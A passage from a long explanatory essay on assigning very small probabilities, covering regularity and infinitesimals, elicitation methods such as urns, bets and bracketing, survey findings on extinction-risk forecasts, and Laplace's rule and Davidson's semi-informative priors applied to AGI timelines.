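Some possible events must have a probability of zero if probabilities are ordinary numbers. Suppose a wheel has an infinitely thin pointer that can stop at any angle. At most 100 angles can each have a probability of 1% or more, because 101 of them would add up to more than 100%. At most 1,000 can have 0.1% or more, at most 10,000 can have 0.01% or more, and so on. Every positive number is at least as large as some number in this sequence, so all the angles with a positive probability fit in a single list, starting with the most likely. But Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no list, even an infinite one, can contain every point on a line or a circle. The angles missing from the list have a probability of zero, and the pointer could stop at any of them.

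An endless series of coin tosses has the same property. The probability that a fair coin lands heads every time is less than 1/2, less than 1/4, less than 1/8, and so on. The only ordinary number that is below all of these and not negative is 0. Every other exact sequence of heads and tails has probability 0 for the same reason, yet one of these sequences, all heads included, will occur.

De Finetti accepted such zeros even when the possible outcomes can be listed. In a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number, each ticket must have probability zero, because if each had the same positive probability, however small, enough tickets would add up to more than 1. Most mathematicians use a rule called countable additivity, under which a list of infinitely many zeros adds up to zero. That rule makes the lottery impossible, because some ticket has to win. De Finetti rejected the rule as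 a requirement on rational credences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

If possible events can have probability zero, it is not obvious how to distinguish them from impossible ones. Thong's *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity* (2023) starts from the observation that a rational person seems more confident in any possible event than in an impossible one. De Finetti and two recent critics of regularity, Alan Hájek and Kenny Easwaran, each proposed using conditional credences to make the distinction. Someone told that the pointer had stopped at either 90° or 180° would give each 50%, although both had probability zero before. Someone told that either it had stopped at 90° or a triangle had four sides would be sure that it had stopped at 90°. Thong gives a counterexample to all three proposals, which rank possible events above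 impossible ones but get other comparisons wrong. His *Not staying regular?* (2025) shows that four somewhat plausible claims about rational credence cannot all be true.

### Can infinitesimals save regularity?

The philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms kept regularity by allowing probabilities to be hyperreal numbers. The mathematician Abraham Robinson had constructed the hyperreals around the middle of the twentieth century. They include all the ordinary numbers and also infinitesimals. A positive infinitesimal is greater than zero but smaller than every positive ordinary number, and it obeys the same rules of arithmetic. With these numbers, every angle on the wheel can have the same positive probability. Howson (2016), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, cites a 1969 proof by Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg, who gave every point between 0 and 1 the same infinitesimal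 probability and still kept the probability of each interval infinitely close to its length.

Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimal probabilities don't let us avoid giving some possible events probability zero. Suppose that someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever. Let *x* be the probability that every toss lands heads, and *y* the probability that every toss after the first does. The first toss has a 1/2 chance of landing heads, so *x* = *y*/2. But the tosses from the second onwards are exactly like the whole series, except that they start a second later, so it seems that *x* = *y*, and therefore *x* = *x*/2. Zero is the only number equal to half of itself, even among the hyperreals.

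Williamson supported the step *x* = *y* by adding an identical coin whose tosses begin at the same time as the first coin's second toss. The probability that the new coin always lands heads should be *x*, because the starting time can't matter. It should also be *y*, because from then on the two coins are tossed at the same times.

Howson replies that the two events do not have the same structure. Only one infinite sequence consists entirely of heads, but two have heads from the second toss onwards, one beginning with heads and the other with tails. So *y* is twice *x*, and neither has to be zero. He returned to the dispute in *Timothy Williamson’s coin-flipping argument* (2019), subtitled "refuted prior to publication".

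Howson counts the sequences correctly, but his answer has an odd consequence. If two identical coins are tossed side by side for ever, the first is twice as likely as the second to land heads every time from then on, only because it had already been tossed once. Howson accepts this sort of result, and concludes that with hyperreals, shifting a series of independent tosses in time can change a probability, which it never does in the ordinary theory. Williamson has therefore shown that anyone who keeps regularity must accept such results, but not that regularity is inconsistent.

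*More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* extends the problem from time to space. One example is an endless sequence of points on the rim of a fair wheel, each one radian (about 57°) further round than the last. No two points coincide, because no whole number of radians makes a whole number of turns. Rotating the set by one radian moves each point to where the next one was, so the rotated set is the original without its first point. If that point has a positive probability, even an infinitesimal one, the rotated set is less probable than the original. Yet rotation should make no difference on a fair wheel. The paper concludes that physical laws that are the same at every place and time could not determine regular chances.

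Ordinary probabilities avoid this because they give both sets zero. Mancosu and Massas mention a measure that Stefan Banach constructed in 1923, which gives every set of points between 0 and 1 a probability that stays the same when the set is shifted. That measure is not regular. Someone who wants a probability for every such set therefore has to choose between regularity and the principle that shifting a set doesn't change its probability. For a fair wheel, that principle seems harder to give up than regularity.

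Another objection concerns the number of outcomes. Pruss (2012), in *Cardinality and Bayesian Regularity*, uses a theorem of set theory to argue that even with infinitesimals, the difficulty returns for larger collections of outcomes. For any system of probability values, some collection is so large that its outcomes can't all have a value above the lowest, just as the wheel had too many angles for the ordinary numbers. Hájek and Easwaran have given similar arguments. Hofweber (2014), in *Cardinality Arguments*, replies that nobody has to choose the numbers first. For any collection of outcomes, some system of hyperreals is large enough to give each outcome a positive probability. Both claims can be true, since Pruss starts from the numbers and Hofweber from the outcomes. The disagreement is over whether a theory of rational credence needs a single set of numbers for every problem.

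Hájek and Easwaran also object that the choice of an infinitesimal is arbitrary. There are infinitely many systems of hyperreals, and half of any infinitesimal is another infinitesimal, so it is hard to see why any one of them would be the right credence for a particular angle. Other philosophers think such a system can be specified. Hájek considers logical and metaphysical versions of regularity in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* and concludes that strict coherence is untenable.

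### Zero in an ordinary forecast

These difficulties don't arise when a question has only a few possible answers. The horse will either win or lose, and the spectator can coherently give both outcomes a positive probability. If the question is when it will cross the line, she can forecast in tenths of a second instead of giving a probability to every exact instant. So the arguments against regularity as a universal law don't justify her zero. Her credences are coherent, but zero is still a bad policy for any event that could happen. If she moved from zero to one in a billion, she would be able to learn from evidence, and her lowest price for the £1 million ticket would rise only from nothing to a tenth of a penny.

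Forecasters can also exclude an event without meaning to. Mancosu and Massas note that on some accounts regularity fails when a possible event has either zero probability or no probability at all. Someone who lists the ways a race could end and divides 100% among them, but forgets that the stewards might abandon it, has left no probability for that result. Adding a line for "anything else" solves the problem without requiring the forecaster to think of every possibility.

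Ruling out zero does not set a lower limit, however. A credence of one in 10³⁰ is regular and strictly coherent. It satisfies Cromwell's rule, its log-odds are a finite −300 decibels, and if the event happens the logarithmic penalty is a finite 69 points. Lindley was content with one in a million for the moon being made of cheese. Someone who gave it one in 10³⁰ would need five missions, each returning independent million-to-one evidence for cheese, to reach 50%. In practice they would be almost as hard to persuade as someone at zero, yet none of the arguments for regularity would count against their credence.

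Someone who gives an event one chance in a billion has already allowed that it could happen, so "nothing is impossible" is not an objection to their estimate. Doubt about their own reasoning may be a good reason for a larger number, but that is a separate argument and depends on how reliable such reasoning is.

A fixed minimum probability for every possible event could not replace the missing limit either. Suppose a forecaster never goes below 1%, and someone offers them tickets in a lottery with ten million numbers and a single prize of £1. They would consider a penny a fair price for every ticket. The whole set would cost them £100,000 and pay £1, so they would lose £99,999 whichever number came up. This guaranteed loss makes the set of bets a Dutch book in de Finetti's original sense, so a minimum of 1% is incoherent in a way that zero is not.

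## How can a feeling of near-certainty be turned into a number?

Someone who accepts that assigning zero is a bad policy still has to choose a number, and the rules of coherence allow both one in a thousand and one in a billion. The choice has to come from what the person believes. A procedure for getting people to state a belief as a number is called an elicitation method. There are several, and all become harder to use below 1%, for different reasons.

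Suppose a football fan says that a particular amateur club is extremely unlikely to win this year's cup. The cup is a knockout competition with 512 clubs, half of them amateur.

### Urns and bets

One method is to offer the fan a choice between two ways of winning £100. She can bet on the club winning the cup, or on drawing the only red ball from an urn of 1,000. If she chooses the urn, she must think the club's chance is below 0.1%. The questioner then offers an urn with one red ball among 10,000. If she now prefers to bet on the club, her credence lies between 0.01% and 0.1%, and the questioner adds red balls until she has no preference between the bets. If that happens at four red balls, her credence is 0.04%. The prize is the same either way, so her answer doesn't depend on how much she values £100.

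With chances this small, though, she has little reason to think hard. A 0.04% chance of £100 is worth 4p, and a 0.01% chance is worth 1p. A prize of £1 million would give her a reason, but only if she believed the questioner would pay it.

*How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes how researchers used such methods to try to get several thousand probabilities from Dutch specialists in cancer of the oesophagus. The doctors said the lotteries often involved rare or unethical situations that they found very hard to imagine, and the method was far too slow. Picturing a hundred patients with particular characteristics didn't work well either, because the cancer is rare in the Netherlands. When the researchers asked for marks on a line from 0 to 1, the doctors seemed to space their marks to look neat. Small probabilities are also hard to mark this way, because on a line 10 centimetres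 long, 0.1% is a tenth of a millimetre from the end.

*Medicine in words and numbers* reports that medical experts worked much faster with a scale that had both words and numbers beside the line, giving 150 to 175 assessments an hour. The experts said that the more uncertain they felt, the more they thought in words. If other people do the same, they will often have only a phrase in mind for the questions they know least about.

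The questioner could instead ask what odds the fan would accept in a bet against the club. If she would risk at most £*L* to win £1, her credence in a win for the club is

*p* = 1 / (*L* + 1)

A limit of £2,000 therefore implies a probability of about 0.05%. But to win £100 at those odds she would have to risk £200,000, and she might well refuse because she can't afford to lose it, however small she thinks the chance of losing is.

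Long bets also tie up the stakes for years. Bouchard's ceiling of 0.02% for AGI by 2034 corresponds to risking £4,999 to win £1. If a third party held the stakes for nine years and paid no interest, even someone certain of winning should refuse, because £4,999 in a savings account at 3% would earn about £1,500. Refusing such a bet therefore reveals almost nothing about a person's credence. Bets on human extinction are even worse, because nobody could collect if it happened.

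### Counting equally confident statements

In his essay *Infinite Certainty*, Yudkowsky uses a count of errors instead of money. He argues that someone who claims to be 99.99% sure of a statement is implying that they could make 10,000 independent statements with the same confidence and be wrong about once. He thinks people might manage this for statements like "2 + 2 = 4", but not for ones like "53 is a prime number". Although 53 is prime, someone who made thousands of such claims would probably make a mistake, perhaps by calling 51 prime when it is 3 × 17.

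By this standard, the fan's 0.04% means that one in 2,500 equally confident predictions would be wrong. To check that number, she can try to remember how often football has surprised her when she felt this sure. If she remembers three surprises in a few hundred such matches, her number should be closer to 1%.

Nobody could carry out the full test for very small probabilities. Making a million statements, one every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day, would take most of a year. The statements also have to be independent. If the fan's predictions all depend on her belief that amateur clubs can't beat professional ones, one mistake could make hundreds of them wrong.

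The answer also depends on which statements a forecaster counts as equally confident. In a lottery with ten million tickets and a single winner, she could say of each ticket that it will lose, and she would be wrong exactly once. So the method allows extreme confidence, which is sometimes easy to justify. To give AGI a probability of 0.02%, she would need 5,000 comparable statements, perhaps about what engineers will fail to invent within nine years, and most people would struggle to list fifty.

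### Adding up the evidence

The fan can also ignore her feeling and start from a prior, meaning her credence before she considers the particular evidence. With 512 clubs and no other information, each has a chance of 1 in 512, or −27 decibels. Suppose an amateur club has won only one of the last 100 cups. About half of the losers were amateurs, so a winner is about 50 times less likely to be amateur than a loser is. Because her club is amateur, she subtracts 17 decibels, which leaves −44, or about 1 in 25,000.

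This is a tenth of the 0.04% she gave in the urn test. She may know something good about this club, or she may have a poor feel for such small numbers. The method doesn't show which is true, but it gives her a reason to reconsider her estimate.

The calculation's weak point is that the 17 decibels come from a single victory. If amateurs had won twice, she would have subtracted only 14 decibels and reached about 1 in 13,000. Small errors also add up. Five adjustments that are each 3 decibels too low make the result 15 decibels too low, a factor of about 30. She could also count the same evidence twice, for example by subtracting more decibels for the club's tiny budget, when most amateur clubs have tiny budgets.

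### Bracketing, and the third-party president

Bracketing places an event between two others whose probabilities are known, one more likely and one less likely. In an interview published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American will die of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that lightning kills about 1 in 300,000, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000 because she thought fatal allergies were probably more common than fatal lightning strikes. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000, but warned that one success didn't show that the method helps on average.

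Comparisons may work better than direct estimates. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) analyses eleven sets of judgements about how common various causes of death are. In a typical set, when the real frequencies of two causes differed by a factor of 100, people's estimates differed by a factor of only about nine. The paper suggests that people distort comparisons among their own beliefs less than they distort absolute frequencies, but nobody has measured this directly.

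Bouchard's comparison between AGI and a third-party president gives an upper bound on the probability of AGI, but no lower bound. She ranked AGI as less likely than the candidate's victory, so its probability must be below the candidate's. When she replaced her rough 0.1% for the candidate with FiveThirtyEight's 1 in 5,000, the upper bound for AGI fell to 0.02%.

The two events can be compared without a logical connection between them, though the critic was right that they have none. Suppose a man knows that he is shorter than his brother, and then learns that the tape measure overstated his brother's height. He should lower the upper limit on his own height, although neither man's height has changed. Bouchard was right in the same way when she answered that she had changed the number and not the belief.

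But that answer works only if she made the ranking without relying on the numbers. Someone who ranked AGI below the candidate because they put AGI at 0.05% and the candidate at 0.1% should reverse the ranking after seeing the new figure. Bouchard said that her intuition about third-party candidates hadn't changed either, so she could keep her ranking. Still, she had just learned that her number for one of these intuitions was five times too high, even though it was for an election with polls and written rules.

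The ranking is also a judgement, and nobody can look up whether it is right. Rodriguez could compare stings with lightning because she knew something about allergies and storms. It is much less clear what people are comparing when they rank a new kind of machine against an election result. Bouchard recognised that other people might have different intuitions about a Jill Stein victory, and they would then get a different number from the same comparison.

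The candidate's probability was also partly arbitrary, because Silver had assumed a 10% chance that the House would choose McMullin. Assuming 50% would have given 1 in 1,000, the ceiling Bouchard started with, and assuming 1% would have given 1 in 50,000. Her original ranking was also about Stein in 2028, whereas the number was for McMullin in 2016. The substitution is safe if Stein's chances are no better than McMullin's were, which seems likely. Another of Bouchard's comparisons had no usable number. She thought it more likely that John F. Kennedy's assassination was a hoax and that he was still alive than that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would be in wide use by the end of 2030.

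Bouchard considered the candidate, lightning and the Kennedy hoax all likelier than the AI forecast she compared them with, so none of them gives a lower limit. Giving only an upper limit is acceptable. EFSA's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* lets experts say just that a probability is "less than 5%" when an exact value is too hard, meaning that they expect their answer would fall in that range if they spent longer on it. Bouchard's 0.02% makes sense as an upper limit of this kind, but one in ten thousand and one in ten billion are both below it. To set a lower limit, she would have to name something she considers less likely than AGI.

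A fair coin supplies comparison events with exact probabilities:

| Heads in a row | Probability | A figure of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | Bouchard's first ceiling for AGI |
| 12 | 1 in 4,096 | her ceiling after the McMullin comparison |
| 17 | 1 in 131,072 | being struck by lightning within nine years |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | Lindley's example for a moon of green cheese |

A forecaster can ask whether AGI by 2034 is more likely than 12 heads in 12 coin tosses, then move up or down the table depending on the answer. The probabilities in the second column are known, so any error must come from the comparison. That error could still be large, because hardly anyone has an intuitive sense of the difference between 17 heads in a row and 20.

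### Five per cent or one in fifteen million

The most striking evidence that the method affects the answer comes from a survey about human extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the risk of various catastrophes. For comparison, it put the main questions to 912 college graduates recruited through an online survey platform. Asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

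The institute then surveyed the same people again and gave them ten examples of known probabilities, such as the 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, the 1 in 300,000 lifetime risk of being killed by lightning, and the 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn will become US president. This time participants had to fill in the *X* in "a 1-in-*X* chance".

| Median answer, by 2100 | Extinction from any cause | Extinction caused by AI |
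|---|---|---|
| Public, percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, "1 in *X*" after examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Superforecasters, percentages | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts, percentages | 6% | 3% |

The public's answer fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause and 600,000 for extinction by AI. Each drop is nearly 60 decibels, about the same as going from even odds to odds of one in a million. For extinction from any cause, the public's first answer was higher than the probability of tossing five heads in a row, and its second was close to the probability of tossing 24 in a row.

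The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Either could lower the answers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see "5%" as less likely or risky than "1 in 20". Someone who wants to convey a small risk might choose a smaller probability when writing it as "1 in *X*". That effect alone seems unlikely to explain a factor of 600,000, but the format also makes very small answers easier to write. Writing "1 in 30,000,000" only requires adding zeros to a familiar number, while the equivalent percentage, about 0.0000033%, could be mistaken for a typing error.

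The examples probably mattered as well. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the institute ran another survey without the lowest examples, and that several people chose the lowest one left. He thought they might be badly calibrated, or might just be trying to say that the risk was very low. In the second case, their number was another way of saying "extremely unlikely", and they would have given a different number if shown a different list.

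Separating the two effects would take at least four groups, so that each format is tested with and without examples. The examples would also be easier to compare if they shared a denominator. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* suggests that frequencies may be more useful than percentages for probabilities below 1%, but advises against comparing frequencies with different denominators. Out of 10 million, the three examples would be 5 million for the coin, 33 for lightning and 1 for the presidency.

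The first answers aren't necessarily more honest than the second. Someone who thinks in whole percentages can't choose anything between 0% and 1%, and even a fairly large percentage can feel low. Karger recalled a *New York Times* podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic that AI wouldn't cause human extinction. Asked whether she meant there was no chance, she replied, in Karger's paraphrase, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%."

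But 1 in 15 million, the public's second answer for extinction from all causes, is hard to defend too. The tournament's superforecasters gave 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000, for extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroids, excluding natural pandemics. That is about 650 times the public's figure. The superforecasters could be wrong, but anyone who accepts the public's figure has to believe that all natural and man-made dangers combined are far less likely to cause extinction than the superforecasters thought these natural causes alone were.

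The median for AI extinction was a similar share of the median for all extinction in both surveys, at 40% in the first and 50% in the second. These ratios are weak evidence because they compare group medians for only two questions, but they suggest that people had a fairly stable view of how large the AI risk was relative to the total, and almost no view of how large the total was. That would favor bracketing, which asks people for comparisons, but a comparison yields a number only if the other event has a known probability.

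In 1999 Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that people who answer "50%" often mean that they have no idea, and aren't stating a probability. A few such answers can greatly raise the mean when the event is rare. If 95 people say one in a million and five say 50%, the mean is 2.5%, but the median is still one in a million. The institute's use of medians guards against this, but it doesn't help when a change of format shifts most people's answers.

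### Are experts affected too?

The way a question is asked affects even experts' answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey that asked AI experts about future developments in two ways. Some questions asked for the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened. Others asked for the probability that it would have happened within 10, 25 or 50 years. The two versions are logically equivalent, except that they ask about different points on the same probability curve, but the wording affected the answers to every prediction question. The researchers averaged the two. The survey doesn't show how large the effect is when the probabilities are tiny.

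When Karger gave his interview in September 2024, the institute had not yet tried the "1 in *X*" question on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees guessed that their answers would change less than the public's did, because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. That seems reasonable, and the superforecasters were clearly willing to give tiny percentages, since their median for extinction by AI before the end of 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. But a much smaller shift would still matter. If the experts' 3% fell by a factor of 600, a thousandth of the public's factor, it would become 1 in 20,000.

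Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of 163 tournament forecasters gave a probability of exactly 0 for extinction by AI, and 10 of 161 did so for extinction by nuclear war. They may have meant zero literally or rounded down a small number instead of writing it out. The "1 in *X*" format would have forced them to choose between the two, since no finite *X* gives a probability of zero.

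*Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Morris, 2023) describes a difficulty that affects every method in this section. People usually treat a very unlikely event as if it had no chance at all, but they give it too much weight when asked to think about it, so the question changes the belief it is supposed to measure. The post announced the institute's plans to test whether skilled forecasters with good incentives could judge tiny probabilities without contradicting themselves, and whether they could do so accurately in simulated worlds where the researchers know the right answer. The institute also planned to try asking whether a risk was higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning.

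By the time of Karger's interview, a team led by Pavel Atanasov had collected forecasts from a few hundred people and found that some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others. Karger said he didn't know whether this would hold with more participants. The institute has also begun testing question framing in LEAP, its survey panel on AI, according to Connacher Murphy, one of its researchers.

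Stan Pinsent, commenting on the 2023 announcement, suspected that the errors run mostly in one direction. He argued that people rarely think about chances as small as 0.000001%, so they are more likely to say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the reverse. The squeezed estimates for causes of death fit this idea, but a different format can push answers far the other way, as it did when the public's estimate fell to 1 in 30 million.

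Pinsent also suggested first asking forecasters for an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrowing the range. Another suggestion was to show forecasters what their answers imply. Someone who gives 1% for extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% for extinction from natural pandemics has implied that natural pandemics account for 80% of the biological risk. If that looks wrong to them, they should change at least one of the numbers.

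## How is a probability estimated for something that has never happened?

Elicitation can only bring out what a person already believes, and a belief about AGI may rest on little evidence. For ordinary events, a forecaster can start from a base rate, which is how often such events have happened. AGI's base rate is zero as long as nobody has built it, and if a forecaster used zero as the probability, no evidence could change it. Statisticians have several ways to get a number above zero from a record with no successes. Their answers rarely differ by much more than a factor of six, and the choice of what to count as the record matters far more.

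### Three estimates from one record

Suppose doctors give a new drug to 300 patients and none of them has a severe reaction. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to estimate the chance that the next patient will have one. His own example was a person who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the event has the same unknown chance of happening in every trial, and that before the first trial every chance from 0 to 1 is equally credible. If the event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the probability that it happens in the next one is

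(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

This formula is the rule of succession. It amounts to adding two imaginary trials to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. For the drug, it gives 1/302, or 0.33%.

A variant named after Harold Jeffreys adds only half an occurrence and half a non-occurrence, so the formula becomes (*s* + ½) / (*n* + 1). It assumes that chances close to 0 or 1 are more credible than those in the middle, because many things almost never happen or almost always do. For the drug, it gives 1/602, or 0.17%.

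The rule of three gives an upper limit instead of a best estimate. If the drug harmed 1% of patients, the probability of 300 in a row having no reaction would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and it would be lower if the drug harmed more. In general, if an event doesn't happen in *n* trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/*n*. The doctors can conclude only that if the drug harmed more than one patient in 100, they would probably have seen a reaction by now.

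| Trials without the event | Laplace | Jeffreys | Rule of three (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 30% |
| 64 | 1.5% | 0.77% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 0.33% | 0.17% | 1% |
| 15,000 | 0.0067% | 0.0033% | 0.02% |

The limit of 30% for ten trials is slightly too high, since the exact figure is 26%, but the approximation improves quickly as the number of trials grows.

The rule of three would require 15,000 trials without AGI to support Bouchard's ceiling of 0.02%. Her forecast covers nine years, so if each trial is a nine-year period, the record would have to go back 135,000 years. A probability that small therefore has to be based on some knowledge about AI beyond the record of failure.

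### This year or this century

The doctors count patients, but forecasters usually count years, and a probability per year can sound very different from the same probability over a lifetime. If an event has a known chance *p* of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in *m* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*

| Chance per year | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
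| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Someone who gives an event a 1% chance each year can say both that it is very unlikely this year and that it will probably happen within a century. If two people each made one of those statements, they could easily think they disagreed. When the total probability is small, multiplying the yearly chance by the number of years is accurate enough, as with Bouchard's nine-year lightning risk. Dividing the total by the number of years gives the yearly chance, so 0.02% over nine years is about 1 in 45,000 a year.

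Compounding a single yearly probability gives too high an answer when the yearly chance is itself uncertain. Suppose a geologist thinks a volcano is equally likely to be extinct or to have a 2% chance of erupting every year. Her probability of an eruption next year is 1%. Her probability of an eruption within fifty years is 32%, but compounding 1% a year gives 39.5%. Over a century, the figures are 43% and 63%. Each quiet year makes it more likely that the volcano is extinct, so she should keep lowering her yearly estimate. A forecaster of AGI is in a similar position, because nobody knows how hard AGI is to build.

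### Counting the years without AGI

Laplace's rule lowers the estimate in this way, and Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, began by applying it to AGI. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He treated each year of research as a trial and started counting in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field. By 2020 there had been 64 failures. The rule gives a probability of 1/66 for the next year, and the probability of failing in all of the next sixteen is

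65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

That leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. The Jeffreys version gives about 11%.

Davidson rejected these figures because Laplace's rule, applied in 1956, would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. The ten-year figure also depends on the unit of time, falling to 83% if a trial lasts two years and rising to 99% if it lasts a month.

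By 2020 the choice of unit hardly matters, since all three give about a 20% chance of AGI in the next sixteen years. The starting date matters a great deal, because counting from the industrial revolution in 1800 gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036, while counting from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's became affordable, gives 43%.

### Davidson's model

Davidson's solution was to replace the 50% with a more believable probability of success in the first year, which we can call *f*. His preferred version keeps Laplace's one imaginary success but increases the number of imaginary failures to

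*b* = 1/*f* − 1

After *n* real years without success, the probability of success within the next *m* years is

*m* / (*b* + *n* + *m*)

When research begins, the chance of success within *b* years is one half. Davidson's central value for *f* was 1/300, which makes *b* 299. For the sixteen years from 2020, the formula gives 16 / (299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%. For the ten years from 2026, if nobody has built AGI yet, it gives 10 / (299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6%. The estimate is lower mostly because the window is shorter. Six more years of failure only reduce the chance for the following year from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370.

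| First-year probability *f* | Within the first 100 years | 2020 to 2036 | 2026 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 9.1% | 1.5% | 0.93% |
| 1/3,000 | 3.2% | 0.52% | 0.32% |
| 1/50,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.02% |

Davidson favoured values of *f* between 1/1,000 and 1/100, and thought anything below 1/3,000 or above 1/50 would be hard to justify. A probability of 0.02% for the ten years from 2026 requires an *f* of about 1/50,000. Someone using that value in 1956 would have expected researchers to need about 50,000 years to reach an even chance of success.

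The years of failure do little to close this gap, because people with a low *f* learn little from them. Davidson's analogy is a traveller who arrives in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. If she first put the chance of rain each day at 1 in 2, she should now put it at 1 in 12. If she started at 1 in 50, she should only move to 1 in 60, because ten dry days are what she expected. Similarly, 70 years without AGI should greatly lower the estimate of someone who expected it in the 1960s, but should hardly change the estimate of someone who expected it to take centuries.

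For the same reason, the starting date matters less in this model than under Laplace's rule. With *f* at 1/300, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is 4.8% if the count begins in 2000 and 2.3% if it begins in 1650, when philosophers were starting to describe reasoning as the manipulation of symbols. It is 0.22% if the count begins in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work. But people invented far less in a Bronze Age year than in a recent one. When Davidson weighted the years before 1956 by population, economic growth or technological progress, they counted as 139 to 220 trials instead of about 7,000, and the chance rose to around 3%.

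Changing the trial from a year to an amount of effort has a larger effect. Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work done by AI researchers, or as a 1% increase in the most computation used to develop a single system. His central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8% with the first definition and to 15% with the second, because both quantities were growing so fast that many trials would fall between 2020 and 2036. He estimated that the total work done by AI researchers was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general.

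He then averaged these versions, gave a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible, and reached 8% by 2036. His low and high sets of assumptions gave 1% and 18%. He also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. This is higher than the simple model's 2.6%, mainly because his calculation includes the growth in effort. The growth figures were forecasts, so an updated estimate would use the actual growth since 2021 instead.

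### Choosing the reference class

The result depends mostly on *f*, and the evidence for its value comes from reference classes, the sets of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable. Davidson used four such classes and called all his arguments from them fairly weak.

He thought the most relevant class was ambitious but feasible technology that an established scientific field is openly trying to build. He listed 11 major advances, which took a median of 75 years. That median alone would put *f* at about 1/76. But the list contains only successes, and AGI may be harder than most of them, so he lowered his estimate to 1/300.

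His best data were for famous mathematical conjectures, the class he considered least relevant. The research group AI Impacts had found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. From the history of technologies that transformed work and society, he derived an upper limit of 1 in 130, assuming there had been two such transformations.

The remaining class was a check on the method. If AGI should be given a few per cent chance per decade because scientists are trying to build it, so should other ambitious projects. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggested mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, and treatments that extend life faster than people age. If forty such projects each had a 2.6% chance of succeeding in the next ten years, we should expect about one to succeed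 in that time. Whether that is absurd depends on which projects are on the list. Davidson assumed that there were ten and that fewer than one would succeed every twenty years on average. He concluded that *f* should be below 1/100, though he put little trust in the exact number.

Some critics doubt that the model has any meaning. A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of it on the forum LessWrong, objected that nobody can say what the "first trial" was, let alone how likely it was to succeed. But a forecaster can start with a longer period, deciding for example that AGI had a 25% chance of arriving within a century of research, and work backwards to an *f* of about 1/300 for the first year. This also removes the problem of choosing between months and years, because a shorter trial gets a smaller *f*. A more serious difficulty is that someone who can't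 judge the first year may not be able to judge the first century either.

Another comment on the forum post proposed counting people instead of years. If the number of people interested in when AGI will arrive keeps doubling until it does, half of them will live during the last doubling, so a typical one should expect AGI soon. But people could have reasoned the same way in 1960, 1980 and 2000. The argument also applies to any goal that attracts growing interest, whether or not anyone is close to reaching it.

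### Who has the burden of proof?

Many people choose a reference class without noticing. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the funder that published Davidson's report, discusses the common reaction that such forecasts are too wild to accept without overwhelming evidence. He suspects this reaction usually comes from a simple way of looking at a claim that makes it seem very unlikely. For example, a founder who says her company will be the next Google may have good arguments, but there are many start-ups and almost none become Google.

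For AI, one such view starts from the number of centuries. Karnofsky thinks AI could make this the most important century in history. Depending on the definition of "human", people have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries. If the future is as long as the past, the chance that any particular century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Even the higher figure is only about 1 in 10,000 per decade, half of Bouchard's ceiling. Someone who accepted this reference class, and also thought AGI would make its century the most important one, would therefore have a starting point low enough for Bouchard's forecast.

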